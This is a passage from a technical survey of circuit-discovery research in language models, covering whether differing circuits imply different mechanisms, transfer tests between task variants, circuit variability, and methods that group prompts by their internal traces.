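Only the exact-recall answers had to be correct. An invented person has no true citizenship, and Sonar Kollektiv is from Berlin. The groups therefore contain examples of different routes to an answer, and any of the first three routes can lead a model to a correct one.

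Causal tracing results differed between the groups. The peak in the middle MLP layers at the end of the subject's name was clear only for exact recall. For guesswork and ordinary text, late layers at the last token of the prompt mattered most, and for heuristics no position stood out. When Saynova and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to the subject, the probability of the answer fell by up to 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for ordinary text.

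They then pooled prompts answered by exact recall, heuristics and guesswork in nearly equal parts. The average effect again peaked at the end of the name, although two thirds of the prompts came from groups that don't clearly show this peak. Exact-recall answers tend to have high probabilities, so restoring an activation can change those probabilities more. Dividing each effect by the total probability lost to the noise made the peak weaker but didn't remove it. A researcher who saw only the pooled result would conclude that the model recalls facts on all these prompts.

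This narrows the older account to some of the correct answers but doesn't refute it, since exact recall shows the same peak even more clearly. Saynova and colleagues also say that reproducing the old result with a mixture doesn't prove that the original data were mixed.

Besides the route, the groups differ in how familiar their subjects are. Heuristic prompts contain invented names, guesswork prompts contain obscure subjects, and exact-recall prompts contain well-known ones. This familiarity might explain part of the difference in the middle layers. The model's confidence also matters, because low-probability answers showed larger effects at the last token. A small classifier could identify the group from the tracing results with 72 to 78% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance, but it may have relied partly on familiarity or confidence.

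A prompt can also belong to more than one group. The model may both recall where Astrid Lindgren was born and associate her name with Sweden. Chughtai and colleagues (2024), cited by Rai and colleagues, found that several independent mechanisms each add to the right answer's score. If both recall and association contribute to an answer, labelling it as recall or heuristic has the same problem as assigning one binding mechanism to each position.

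Using prompts on which the routes disagree worked for entity binding and might work here too. The novelist Kazuo Ishiguro is a British citizen with a Japanese name, so recall and the name heuristic predict different countries. If the middle MLP layers supply the remembered fact, ablating them at the end of his name should shift the model's answer from Britain towards Japan. For Astrid Lindgren, both routes lead to Sweden, so the same ablation might only make the model less confident.

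## When do two different circuits amount to two mechanisms?

When researchers find different circuits for two kinds of input, they often infer that the model has two mechanisms. Two large-scale studies from 2026 tested this inference and seem to disagree. Rai and colleagues found that circuits often fail to transfer between variants of the same task, and they take this as evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that circuits can differ in many edges and still appear to perform the same computation.

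### Transfer between variants of a task

Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of the four tasks from their mixing experiment: 7 of IOI, 17 of entity binding, 5 of addition and 3 of sequence completion. They compared only variants that differ in a single respect: complexity (adding two numbers or three), syntax (the order of the names in an IOI sentence) or vocabulary (calling the people Mary and John, or Person X and Person Y). The number of prompts and the circuit size were the same as in the mixing experiment.

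To see whether the circuit for variant i transfers to variant j, they compared it with j's own circuit on j's test prompts:

shortfall = f(circuit j on prompts j) − f(circuit i on prompts j)

Some shortfall can arise by chance, because faithfulness depends on which prompts are in the test set. Rai and colleagues therefore estimated a noise floor for each variant. They drew two random samples of 200 from its 200 test prompts, allowing repeats, and measured how much the same circuit's faithfulness differed between the samples. They repeated this 2,000 times and set the floor at the difference that only 5% of the repetitions exceeded. The floors ranged from 1.3 to 21.9 percentage points, with a median of 5.6. They counted a transfer as failed if the shortfall was larger than the floors of both variants.

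In GPT-2 small, for example, the circuit for sentences about Mary and John recovered 56% of the model's behaviour on sentences about Person X and Person Y, where the dedicated circuit recovered 83%. The shortfall was 27 points and the floor was 4, so the transfer failed. It also failed in the other direction, by 13 points. The results for all 136 pairs, across three models, were:

| Task | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | Transfer neither way |
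|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs in the last column as their strongest evidence for separate mechanisms.

### What one-way transfer can mean

Most pairs transferred in one direction only. Rai and colleagues give two possible explanations: one mechanism may include the other, or two distinct mechanisms may partly overlap. The first would fit the results for IOI sentences with two and three people in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The three-person circuit recovered 98% of the behaviour on two-person sentences, but the two-person circuit recovered only 57% on three-person sentences. The model may do everything it does for two people, plus something extra for the third.

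A third explanation is that one circuit is worse than the other. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for lists of three objects recovered only 41% of the behaviour on its own test prompts. On each of the six other list lengths, it did much worse than the circuit found for that length, and those six circuits all outperformed it on lists of three. All six pairs therefore count as one-way transfer, but the search may only have found a poor circuit for lists of three.

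The same problem affects the two name orders in GPT-2 small. On BABA sentences, the ABBA circuit recovered 52% and the BABA circuit recovered 85%, a gap of 33 points. But the ABBA circuit recovered only 59% on ABBA sentences, so it lost just 7 points by moving to the other order. Most of the gap reflects how good the two circuits are, and it is little help in judging whether the model treats the orders differently.

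The rule can also count a small loss as a failure. On addition, every circuit recovered at least 90% of the behaviour on every variant, yet the rule classifies two of the five pairs as one-way transfer because the noise floors there were at most 3 points.

In three of the seven pairs that failed both ways, one circuit still recovered over 90% of the behaviour on the other variant. In Qwen, for example, the circuit for the last of eight objects recovered 96% of the behaviour when the question was about the third object. This counts as a failure because the third object's own circuit recovered 108%. In the other four pairs, neither circuit recovered as much as 80% of the behaviour on the other variant. These pairs are the first and last objects in Llama, and the change from names to labels in all three models.

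Replacing the names with labels also changes the word from which the model makes its prediction. A labelled sentence ends "Person X gave a drink to Person", so the model predicts the letter from "Person" instead of from "to". It could look for whatever followed "Person" earlier in the sentence, as an induction head does. This shortcut isn't available at the last word of an ordinary IOI sentence, which is a plausible reason for a second mechanism, or at least for an extra step.

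The noise floor covers variation in the test prompts but not in the prompts used to find the circuit. Including that variation would probably raise the floor. One of the seven pairs has a shortfall of 5.9 points against a floor of 5.3, so with a higher floor it might no longer count as a failure both ways.

### Copying rare and common words

The Darmstadt researchers kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were. Each prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. The task requires the same copying rule whether the words are rare or common.

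They sorted words into four bands by how often each word occurs in the models' training text, and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition drew words from all the bands in proportion to their frequency. For each condition, they made three separate sets of prompts and ran ACDC on each set in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

In every model, circuits from the same word-frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. The difference was small but statistically reliable, with a Jaccard index of 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands in the largest model. In the four larger models, rarer words also gave larger circuits. A researcher who ran one search per band would find quite different edges and, from the edges alone, might conclude that the model has a special mechanism for rare words.

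To test this, the Darmstadt researchers took the core of edges found in all five conditions, added the edges found in only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on every condition. They define transfer efficiency as the average gain on the other conditions divided by the gain on the band where the edges were found. It would be close to 0 if the edges served only their own band and 1 if they helped all conditions equally. In the largest model, accuracy rose by an average of 0.733 on the other conditions and by 0.756 on the edges' own band, an efficiency of 0.97. The other models scored between 0.81 and 0.96. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by at most 0.03.

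A broader core, made up of the edges found in at least three of the five conditions, recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The edges specific to a band also rarely appeared in more than one circuit, and only 1 to 2% of them were in all three circuits from their band, compared with 57 to 82% of the edges common to all conditions.

The researchers also ran interchange tests, in which they swapped activations between bands. They ran a model on a prompt with rare words, took the residual stream at the last token, and patched it into a run on a prompt with common words. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output was the rare target word at least 94% of the time. Swaps within a band succeeded at most 0.4 percentage points more often.

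This shows that the model represents the copied word compatibly across bands. It is weaker evidence that the model finds the word in the same way, because the swaps worked best in the last quarter of the layers, where the residual stream may already contain the answer.

The Darmstadt researchers call the pattern phantom specialization. The circuits look specialized for different inputs, but functional tests give no reliable evidence that their computations differ accordingly.

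### Why one mechanism can yield many circuits

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes the different circuits to the search having to choose between edges that can do the same job. Suppose the target word can reach the output by route X or route Y, and either is enough. Suppose also that ACDC deletes a route if removing it changes the output by less than 0.001 (all numbers here are invented). With common words, removing X changes the output by 0.0009, so ACDC deletes X and then has to keep Y. With rare words, the change is 0.0011, so ACDC keeps X and can delete Y. If it does, the two circuits share neither route, although both routes work for all the words.

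If this explanation is right, edges specific to a band should have scores close to the cut-off. The researchers checked this with a different method, EAP-IG, ranking every edge and comparing its rank with the size of the circuit. For a circuit of 1,000 edges, the median rank of the band-specific edges would be between about 1,100 and 3,300, depending on the model, which is just outside the circuit or well outside it. The median rank of edges common to all conditions would be between 390 and 500.

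Chen and colleagues (2026), whom Rai and colleagues cite, also report in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that several circuits with low overlap can support the same task. The search could return different circuits because its scores are noisy, because several small circuits are sufficient, or because the model has backup routes, so these results don't show that the model runs several complete routes in parallel. The Darmstadt researchers find direct evidence for noise and for several sufficient circuits, but not for backup routes. They suggest testing for backup routes by ablating several of the circuits together.

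The researchers repeated part of the study with a subject-verb agreement task, using prompts in which a noun of the opposite number separates the subject from "is" or "are". Edges specific to one band again helped the other bands, with a transfer efficiency of 0.94 to 0.99, and the edges found in most conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. But one of the five models performed slightly better, by 1.9 percentage points, on the band where its circuit was found. Rarer nouns didn't consistently give larger circuits. The researchers didn't repeat the interchange tests on this task.

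### Could the frequency study have missed a real difference?

Failing to find specialisation means little if the method couldn't have found it, so the Darmstadt researchers trained ten small transformers to follow two known rules. Each prompt begins with a cue that indicates which rule applies. Under the first rule, the model must copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the query. Under the second, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table of word pairs memorised in training.

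Seven models learned both rules, and in six of them the rules relied on different components. Ablating the attention heads in the last three of the four layers damaged copying but spared the memorised answers, while ablating the MLPs in those layers did the reverse. The researchers then ran the same circuit search on these six models:

| | Same rule | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between circuits | 0.79 | 0.21 |
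| Accuracy after transfer | 0.999 | 0.58 |

The score measures how often the model prefers the right answer to the other rule's answer, so 0.58 is close to guessing. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms when one relies on attention and the other on MLPs. Two ways of copying that both use attention would be harder to tell apart, and the control doesn't show that the method can distinguish them.

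Depending on the model, the main study had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points on the band where a circuit was found. It would often miss smaller advantages.

The band-specific edges helped their own band slightly more, by 1.6 to 2.9 points, and the difference was statistically significant in all five models. The researchers attribute it to patching, because it almost disappeared when they set the ablated activations to zero. But with zeros, adding the edges in the three largest models raised accuracy by less than half a point on any band, which left almost no effect to compare. With average activations, the advantage in those models was 5 to 7 points. That wasn't statistically significant, but it was larger than with patching, so the result with zeros doesn't establish that patching caused the difference.

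Whole circuits also transferred less evenly than the band-specific edges did. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were correct 92% of the time on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands were correct only 72% of the time on rare words. The researchers attribute this to size, because the larger circuits for rare words contain most of the edges in the smaller ones. The agreement results support this explanation, since rarer nouns didn't give systematically larger circuits there and the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models. Even so, a circuit that is correct 72% of the time isn't a full substitute for one from the matching band.

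ACDC keeps or deletes each edge at all token positions together, so two bands could use the same edge at different positions and the circuits wouldn't show it. A separate check found that the bands differ very slightly in how importance is spread over positions. The study also didn't examine features inside a component. In GPT-2 small, for example, one IOI head receives different signals for the two name orders, and a transfer test that keeps or removes whole edges can't detect that kind of difference.

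The answer did appear later for rare words. Measured with the logit lens, the model's prediction settled 78 to 90% of the way through the layers for rare words and 61 to 72% for common ones. The researchers don't know why. The model may perform the same steps more slowly on rare words, or it may take an additional step that doesn't show up in the edges.

### How much do circuits differ anyway?

A difference between the circuits for two categories is informative only if it is larger than the difference between circuits found on two samples from one category. Méloux and colleagues measured the variation between samples by resampling the same dataset 100 times, for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two Llama models with a billion parameters. The resulting circuits had an average overlap (Jaccard index) of 0.56. Many of the circuits were small, which makes the index sensitive to single edges. Two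 seven-edge circuits that share five edges have an index of 5/9, or about 0.56.

Part of the reason is that an edge's effect varies a lot between prompts. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was often about half its average, and when the effect was estimated with edge attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. If the two are equal, a mean over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of that average. Edges near the cut-off whose scores differ by less than that can easily swap ranks from one sample of prompts to the next.

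Rewording the prompt gives another baseline. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuits that language models use to rate a text on qualities such as grammar. They found one circuit with the original prompt and another after rewording the instruction, for example from "how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to "rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence". In a further version, they also renamed labels in the prompt, such as "Sentence:" to "Input:".

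The overlaps from these studies can be set beside those between frequency bands:

| What changed | Study | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of prompts | Méloux and colleagues | 0.56 |
| Sample of prompts | Rai and colleagues | 0.58 |
| Sample of prompts | Feldhus and colleagues | 0.35 to 0.77 |
| Sample of words within a frequency band | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | 0.39 to 0.80 |
| Frequency band | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | 0.37 to 0.76 |
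| Wording of the instruction | Feldhus and colleagues | 0.54 to 0.74 |
| Wording and labels | Feldhus and colleagues | 0.32 to 0.50 |

The ranges cover different models and, for Feldhus and colleagues, different tasks. They conclude that rewording the instruction changes a circuit about as much as resampling does. The comparison somewhat understates the effect of rewording, because each reworded circuit came from the full dataset, while the resampled circuits came from halves of it and were therefore noisier. Renaming the labels had a clearly larger effect, reducing the overlap almost to the level between different rating tasks. Few people would say that the labels "Input:" and "Sentence:" call for different ways of judging grammar, so even an overlap well below the resampling baseline doesn't establish a second mechanism.

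High overlap between circuits can also mislead. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found a circuit for each prompt in six tasks, across five models. They defined a task's circuit as the parts that appear in at least half of its prompts' circuits, and measured consistency as the share of each prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they compared how much accuracy on a task dropped after ablating its own circuit with how much it dropped after ablating another task's circuit.

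When circuits were built from attention heads and whole MLP layers, consistency was high, with a median of 89% using EAP-IG, but the circuits were barely specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuit for a different task. Many of the same MLP layers appear in the circuits for addition, IOI and school science questions, so finding them in two circuits is little evidence that the circuits share a mechanism.

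When the parts were single neurons, the pattern reversed. Ablating a task's own circuit did far more damage than ablating another task's circuit, but the median consistency was only 4%. The same inputs can therefore appear to share one mechanism or to have almost nothing in common, depending on how finely the researcher divides the network.

The search method can affect which circuit is found more than the task does. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which traces importance back through the network by different rules. The circuits the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while the circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A researcher comparing two categories should therefore at least use the same method for both. These overlap figures count components instead of edges, so they aren't directly comparable with the table.

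### Where the two studies are compatible

Rai and colleagues and the Darmstadt researchers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, partly because they changed different things. Rai and colleagues changed the prompt's structure, its length or the position of the answer, and any of these changes might require a different computation. The Darmstadt researchers changed only which words the model has to copy. Their agreement prompts also keep a single sentence frame, so the results from those prompts don't conflict with the two groups of circuits that other researchers found across 15 templates.

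The results are most similar where the tasks are most similar. Sequence completion is also a copying task, and all nine pairs in that study transferred in both directions. Neither group has found evidence of more than one mechanism for copying.

Each study also contains an example of the other's main point. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuits for adding two and three numbers had an overlap of just 0.36 but performed equally well on both kinds of sum, which looks like phantom specialization. In the frequency study, circuits found with rare words worked much better on common words than circuits found with common words worked on rare ones. This could count as one-way transfer by the standard of Rai and colleagues. The Darmstadt researchers interpret it as a difference in circuit size, though others might interpret it as a second mechanism.

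The two groups also measure success differently. Rai and colleagues calculate faithfulness from the logit difference, which is how far the right answer's logit exceeds a wrong answer's, while the Darmstadt researchers count how often the right answer comes first. If a circuit's logit difference falls from 6 to 3, its faithfulness falls by about half, but the circuit may still get every answer right. Some of the losses that Rai and colleagues record might therefore not show up in a test of accuracy.

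Researchers still disagree about how to interpret a moderate loss in transfer. The Darmstadt researchers don't claim that every difference between circuits is spurious, and they agree that evidence for specialisation should come from transfer tests. But if ordinary variation in circuits can produce one-way transfer, we can't use the 86 pairs in that group to estimate how often a task has several mechanisms.

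### From low overlap to direct intervention

Low overlap is the weakest evidence of two mechanisms. It can result from noise, redundant edges or a change of label, and it barely predicts transfer. In the study by Rai and colleagues, the median overlap was 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Even 0.45 is above the 0.36 for the two kinds of addition.

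A failed transfer in one direction is better evidence, because it shows that the difference affects what the circuit can do. To rule out a poor circuit as the cause, researchers can find several circuits for each category and test them on new prompts from both categories. The Darmstadt researchers ran the same-category test and found that a circuit from one set of prompts was almost exactly as accurate on another set from the same band, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.02. A loss on another category would also have to exceed this kind of variation to count as a failed transfer.

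The scoring must also keep only the edges that the search selected. Many studies instead keep every outgoing edge of any component that contributes one. In the largest Pythia model, doing so raised the accuracy of the core common to all conditions from 0.12 to about 0.97. A circuit scored this way could seem to transfer because of edges that were never in it.

Failure in both directions is stronger evidence still, because a circuit that is simply worse than the other would normally do worse in only one direction. Each search favours edges that suit its own prompts, which could produce a small loss both ways. That might explain a shortfall of 6 points, but it is unlikely to explain the 27 and 13 points between names and labels in GPT-2 small. Even a large loss both ways shows only that each circuit lacks something the other category needs, not whether the missing part is a separate mechanism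 or one additional step.

The strongest evidence for two mechanisms comes from intervening on the supposed difference between the circuits. In the models with two known rules, ablating attention heads damaged only copying, and ablating MLPs damaged only the memorised answers. These opposite effects show that the rules depend on different parts of the model. If one rule were merely harder, both ablations should have hurt that rule more.

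Researchers could test the IOI labels in a similar way, first by removing the repeated word so that the sentence reads "X and Y went to the store, X gave a drink to". If the circuit for names works on this version, the word "Person" caused the failure, not the letters. They could then return to the labelled sentences and patch the signal that marks X and Y as following "Person", but only where heads at the last token receive it. If the model can no longer find the right letter, it relies on a cue that it can't use in sentences about Mary and John.

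## Can inputs be grouped by what happens inside the model?

For most of the partitions so far, researchers first sorted the inputs themselves, such as sums by their carries or sentences by their template, and then compared the circuits. They can instead trace what the model does on each input, group the inputs with similar traces, and only then look for a circuit in each group. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* grouped IOI prompts in roughly this way. Researchers hope such groups will follow differences in the model's computation, including differences that nobody thought to look for.

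### Early attempts on ordinary text

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, started from ordinary text instead of a task. They suspected that a language model learns a long list of separate skills, and they wanted to sort tokens by the skill that the model uses to predict them. For each prediction, they computed the gradient of the loss, which shows how each of the model's parameters would have to change to improve that prediction. If two predictions rely on the same part of the model, their gradients should point in similar directions. With g_i for the gradient on prediction i, scaled to length 1, the similarity is

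similarity(i, j) = 1 − arccos(g_i · g_j) / π

Two gradients in the same direction score 1, unrelated ones 0.5 and opposite ones 0.

Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and had an algorithm divide them into 400 groups. Many of the groups made sense. One contained numbered sequences, where the model has to supply the next number, whichever number that is. But most groups consisted of predictions of a single token. The researchers found that the predictions in such a group usually had more in common than the token. But a gradient depends partly on the right answer, so some of the similarity may come from the output and not from how the model reached it.

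The method also assumes that each prediction uses only one skill, which Michaud and colleagues call "likely unrealistic". When they compared models of increasing size, the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes, as we would expect if several skills contributed to each prediction. A prompt that uses two skills doesn't belong in either skill's group alone.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) added the step of finding a circuit for each group. They used the same small model and again kept only confident, correct predictions. They also dropped cases where the last token and the answer had appeared together earlier in the text, since the model can predict these by copying. They tried several kinds of trace, including activations, estimated effects on the right answer, and gradients. This produced thousands of circuits made of sparse autoencoder features.

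Two groups of inputs that had looked uniform turned out to combine mechanisms. In one group, the model predicts "to" before a verb. Some features respond to words that can come directly before "to", as in "They were excited to", while others respond to an object between an earlier verb and "to", as in "They asked us to". A finer grouping might have separated these two kinds of sentence.

In the other group, the model continues numbered lists. One feature detects that a 3 followed the same word earlier in the text, and another turns the 3 into a 4. Marks and colleagues describe this group too as a union of distinct mechanisms, but here the model can use both features on the same prompt, one after the other, so no way of sorting prompts would separate them.

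### DCD-Cluster step by step

Rai and colleagues apply the idea to the usual circuit tasks. They call the general approach data-driven circuit discovery and their own version of it DCD-Cluster. It works as follows:

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately, using EAP-IG. Each prompt now has an attribution vector, a list with one score for every edge in the model.
2. Keep the edges with the largest scores, ignoring the sign, until they make up 99% of the prompt's total. Replace the scores of these edges with 1 and all the others with 0.
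3. Compress each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the prompts differ most.
4. Sort the prompts into K groups with k-means. This algorithm places K centres, assigns each prompt to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its prompts, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
5. Try different values of K and choose one.
6. Find a circuit for each group by averaging the edge scores within that group only.

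Suppose a prompt has five edges, with scores of 60, −30, 9.5, 0.3 and −0.2. Without their signs, the scores add up to 100, and the first three make up 99.5%, so the prompt becomes 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. This conversion makes prompts comparable even if the model's preference for the right answer is much stronger on some than on others. But it also discards the sign, so an edge that scores 30 on one prompt and −30 on another gets a 1 on both, although it helps on one and harms on the other. Rai and colleagues report similar results when they skip this step.

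To choose K, they use the gap statistic. For each K from 2 to 20, it measures how tightly the prompts cluster around their centres, compared with points scattered at random over the same range. The rule picks the smallest K for which

Gap(K) ≥ Gap(K + 1) − s

where s allows for random variation in the scattered points. In words, it stops adding groups once another group would bring no clear gain.

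For comparison, Rai and colleagues randomly split the same prompts into the same number of groups, with the same sizes, and found a circuit for each group.

### Separating different tasks

The first test used pools of about 1,000 prompts from two to four tasks, depending on the model. In GPT-2 small, the pool contained IOI and sequence completion, with three variants of each. DCD-Cluster produced four groups of IOI prompts and three of sequence completion, and no group mixed the two tasks. The IOI circuits had near-zero faithfulness on sequence completion, and the sequence-completion circuits did almost as badly on IOI. The groups also split by task in the two larger models, with seven groups for three tasks in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 11 for four tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The random groups mixed the tasks, and their circuits worked on both, as did circuits from deliberately mixed datasets.

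This is an easy test, because the prompts of different tasks differ in almost every respect. The corrupted prompts also differ, and they affect which edges can get a nonzero score. Still, the test shows that DCD-Cluster would have detected the kind of mixture that a single faithful circuit can hide.

The number of groups isn't the number of mechanisms, though. Sequence-completion circuits found using lists of different lengths all transferred to one another, so the three groups in GPT-2 small probably don't represent three ways of completing a sequence.

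### Separating variants of one task

Rai and colleagues looked first within tasks, at the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction. DCD-Cluster put the two variants in different groups for all seven pairs. All IOI prompts and 87 to 99% of entity-binding prompts ended up in groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random assignment.

The circuits from these groups gave less clear results. In four of the seven pairs, there was a clear boundary, with some circuits faithful on one variant and others on the other. A fifth pair had a weaker, lopsided boundary. Random groups produced a boundary in two pairs, and with only seven pairs, the difference could easily be due to chance. In the other within-task comparisons, where circuits had transferred in at least one direction, DCD-Cluster had no consistent advantage over random groups.

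For all these within-task results, Rai and colleagues set K to the number of variants they had written, because the gap statistic worked poorly. On pools with two or three variants, it returned a median of 10 groups, which scattered each variant over several groups. They call their setting an oracle choice, since it uses information that a researcher exploring new data wouldn't have. The comparison with random groups is still fair, because the algorithm isn't given each prompt's variant and the random groups use the same K. But the number of groups now comes from human categories, so when K is set to 2, the method can't discover that the model makes no division or that it divides the prompts into five groups.

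Groups and transfer tests can also disagree. Three comparisons from the full results show this:

| Variants | Model | Groups | Transfer between circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI with names or with labels | All three | Separated exactly | Fails both ways |
| Sums of two or of three numbers | Llama | Separated exactly | Works both ways |
| Lists of two boxes with a comma or a full stop between them | Qwen | Evenly mixed | Fails one way |

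The groups for sums are as clean as those for names and labels, although the difference between the sum groups' traces doesn't seem to matter for the answer. For the lists, the groups may be a better guide than the circuit found on lists with full stops. That circuit recovered only 45% of the behaviour on its own prompts, so its failure on the other lists is weak evidence about the model.

*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) reports a more worrying case from a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each input through only some of its parts. The study grouped inputs by their route and looked within each group for components that tend to be active together. The pattern held up against a control with random groups. But ablating these components lowered the model's loss, and lowered it more on inputs from outside the group. Components can therefore have a real tendency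 to be active together on a group of inputs even if the model doesn't need them for those inputs.

### Grouping parts of the model instead of inputs

When a model uses two mechanisms on the same prompt, as on the numbered lists, grouping the model's internal parts makes more sense than grouping prompts. Several recent methods do this with attribution graphs, which show how internal features or neurons influence one another and the output on a given prompt. These graphs are hard to read, so researchers merge related nodes into "supernodes", usually by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce this manual work.

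*ADAG* (2026) groups neurons and labels the groups without human help. In one test, the model answered a prompt about Dallas with "Austin" at 96.5% probability. Ablating a group labelled "capital city first token" changed the answer to "Texas". Ablating one labelled "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Both results fit the labels, though ablating most other groups had little effect.

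*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) combines the two kinds of grouping. It uses the method of Marks and colleagues to find circuits that do similar things, then compresses each circuit into supernodes and looks for features that repeatedly appear in the same supernode. For number sequences, this produced a group of features that detect an opening bracket and a group of induction features.

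In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divide up the model before choosing any task. They trained a small, 67-million-parameter model on general text and split its weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to nearly the original matrices. The splitting method favoured a split in which the model needs as few pieces as possible on any given input. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token position. Because the pieces come from the whole range of training text, researchers can describe a pronoun prompt and a bracket prompt with the same set of pieces, without first deciding that these are two tasks.

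Bushnaq and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that describing the model accurately on each input isn't enough. Someone could invent a separate component for every input and choose its parameters to reproduce the model's output on that input exactly. Each description would be perfectly faithful, but together they would form a lookup table that wouldn't explain how the model works or predict what it will do on a new input.

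To exclude such cases, they require that the pieces the model doesn't need on an input can be ablated in any combination, fully or partly, without changing the output much. Descriptions of different inputs can then be combined. If S₁ and S₂ are the pieces needed on inputs x₁ and x₂, then

f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) and f(x₂ | S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂)

where f(x | S) is the output on x when only the pieces in S are present. Adding the pieces for the second input leaves the answer on the first one nearly unchanged. Researchers could try the same check on ordinary circuits by merging the circuits of all the prompts in a group and testing the result on each prompt.

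The actual model only partly meets this requirement. When an algorithm searched for the most harmful combination of ablations, the output still somewhat resembled the original after 20 steps, but no longer did after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their pieces are robust enough for descriptions of single inputs to add up to a description of the whole model.

### One circuit per prompt

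A researcher could avoid grouping by analyzing each prompt separately. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) looks for a circuit that explains the answer to a single question, such as a multiple-choice question about medicine. Such questions don't come with a dataset of near-identical prompts.

Without averaging, the usual scores become unreliable. On IOI in GPT-2 small, circuits of 1,000 edges found from a single prompt recovered on average less than half of the model's performance on that same prompt. A circuit of the same size found from the whole dataset recovered about 65% of the performance on the dataset. (The comparison isn't quite even, because results that are too high and too low can cancel out over a dataset.)

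Wu and Barez give two reasons. Gradients on a single prompt are noisy, so an irrelevant edge can get a high score. Averaging over many prompts would reduce this noise. Each edge is also scored separately, but a circuit works only if its edges work together. Suppose two edges are useful only as a pair, and the prompt's scores rank one 990th and the other 1,010th. A limit of 1,000 edges keeps the first and cuts the second, so the circuit fails. If the scores shift slightly on a paraphrase and both edges rank in the top 1,000, the circuit found there also works on the original prompt.

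Wu and Barez therefore find one circuit from the original prompt and one from each of nine paraphrases, test all ten on the original, and keep the best. To measure success, they adapt the measure from Mueller and colleagues that also penalises overshooting. With f for ordinary faithfulness, the score of a single circuit is

NDF = 1 − min(|1 − f|, 1)

A circuit with f = 0.7 and one with f = 1.3 both score 0.7, and one with f = 2.15 scores 0. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, circuits with 1.3% of the edges of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct averaged 0.6. Circuits found from the original question alone needed about half of the edges to do as well. Averaging the scores over the question and its paraphrases didn't help, perhaps because it also lowers the scores of edges that matter only for the original wording.

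Taking the best of ten circuits raises the score even if the circuits differ only by chance, and with a single prompt there are no held-out prompts to test the best one on. To address this possibility, Wu and Barez took one IOI prompt and compared 500-edge circuits found from the prompt, from its paraphrases and from the whole dataset. All of the circuits shared 66 edges, and another 23 were missing only from the original prompt's circuit. This suggests that the circuits share a core that the original prompt's scores only partly capture, but it is only one example.

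Wu and Barez found further support in an intervention on 32 prompts with a strong gender bias. They removed the gender-related features found in either the best or the worst of the ten circuits. The bias, measured as a difference in logits, fell by 0.81 with the best circuits and by 0.23 with the worst. The best circuits seem more useful for changing the model's behaviour, although most of the bias remained.

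The method still relies on a human category, because someone has to decide what counts as a paraphrase. For MMLU, GPT-4o reworded the questions. For addition, Wu and Barez swapped the numbers, and for IOI they took nine other sentences from the dataset. The IOI choice treats all IOI sentences as equivalent, even though GPT-2 small handles the two name orders partly differently.

A circuit for one prompt is also less general. It may explain why the model answered "Mary" in this sentence, but not what will happen if the names change places or a third person appears. To find that out, researchers have to compare circuits from many prompts, so they again have to decide how to group the prompts.

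### What the researcher still chooses

Even with an automatic method, people choose the pool of inputs, the trace, the distance measure, the number of groups and a name for each group.

An algorithm can only find groups that the pool contains. Both studies of ordinary text left out the model's incorrect or low-confidence predictions, so neither could find a mechanism behind the model's errors. Rai and colleagues included equal numbers of each variant they had written, which made the variants easy to find. In a random pool, k-means might merge a rare kind of prompt, such as sums whose carry passes through a nine, into a larger group even if the model processes it differently.

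The choice of trace can matter just as much. Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG and relevance patching rank a model's components quite differently on the same input, with an average rank correlation of 0.36. Clustering could therefore group inputs differently depending on which method produced the traces.

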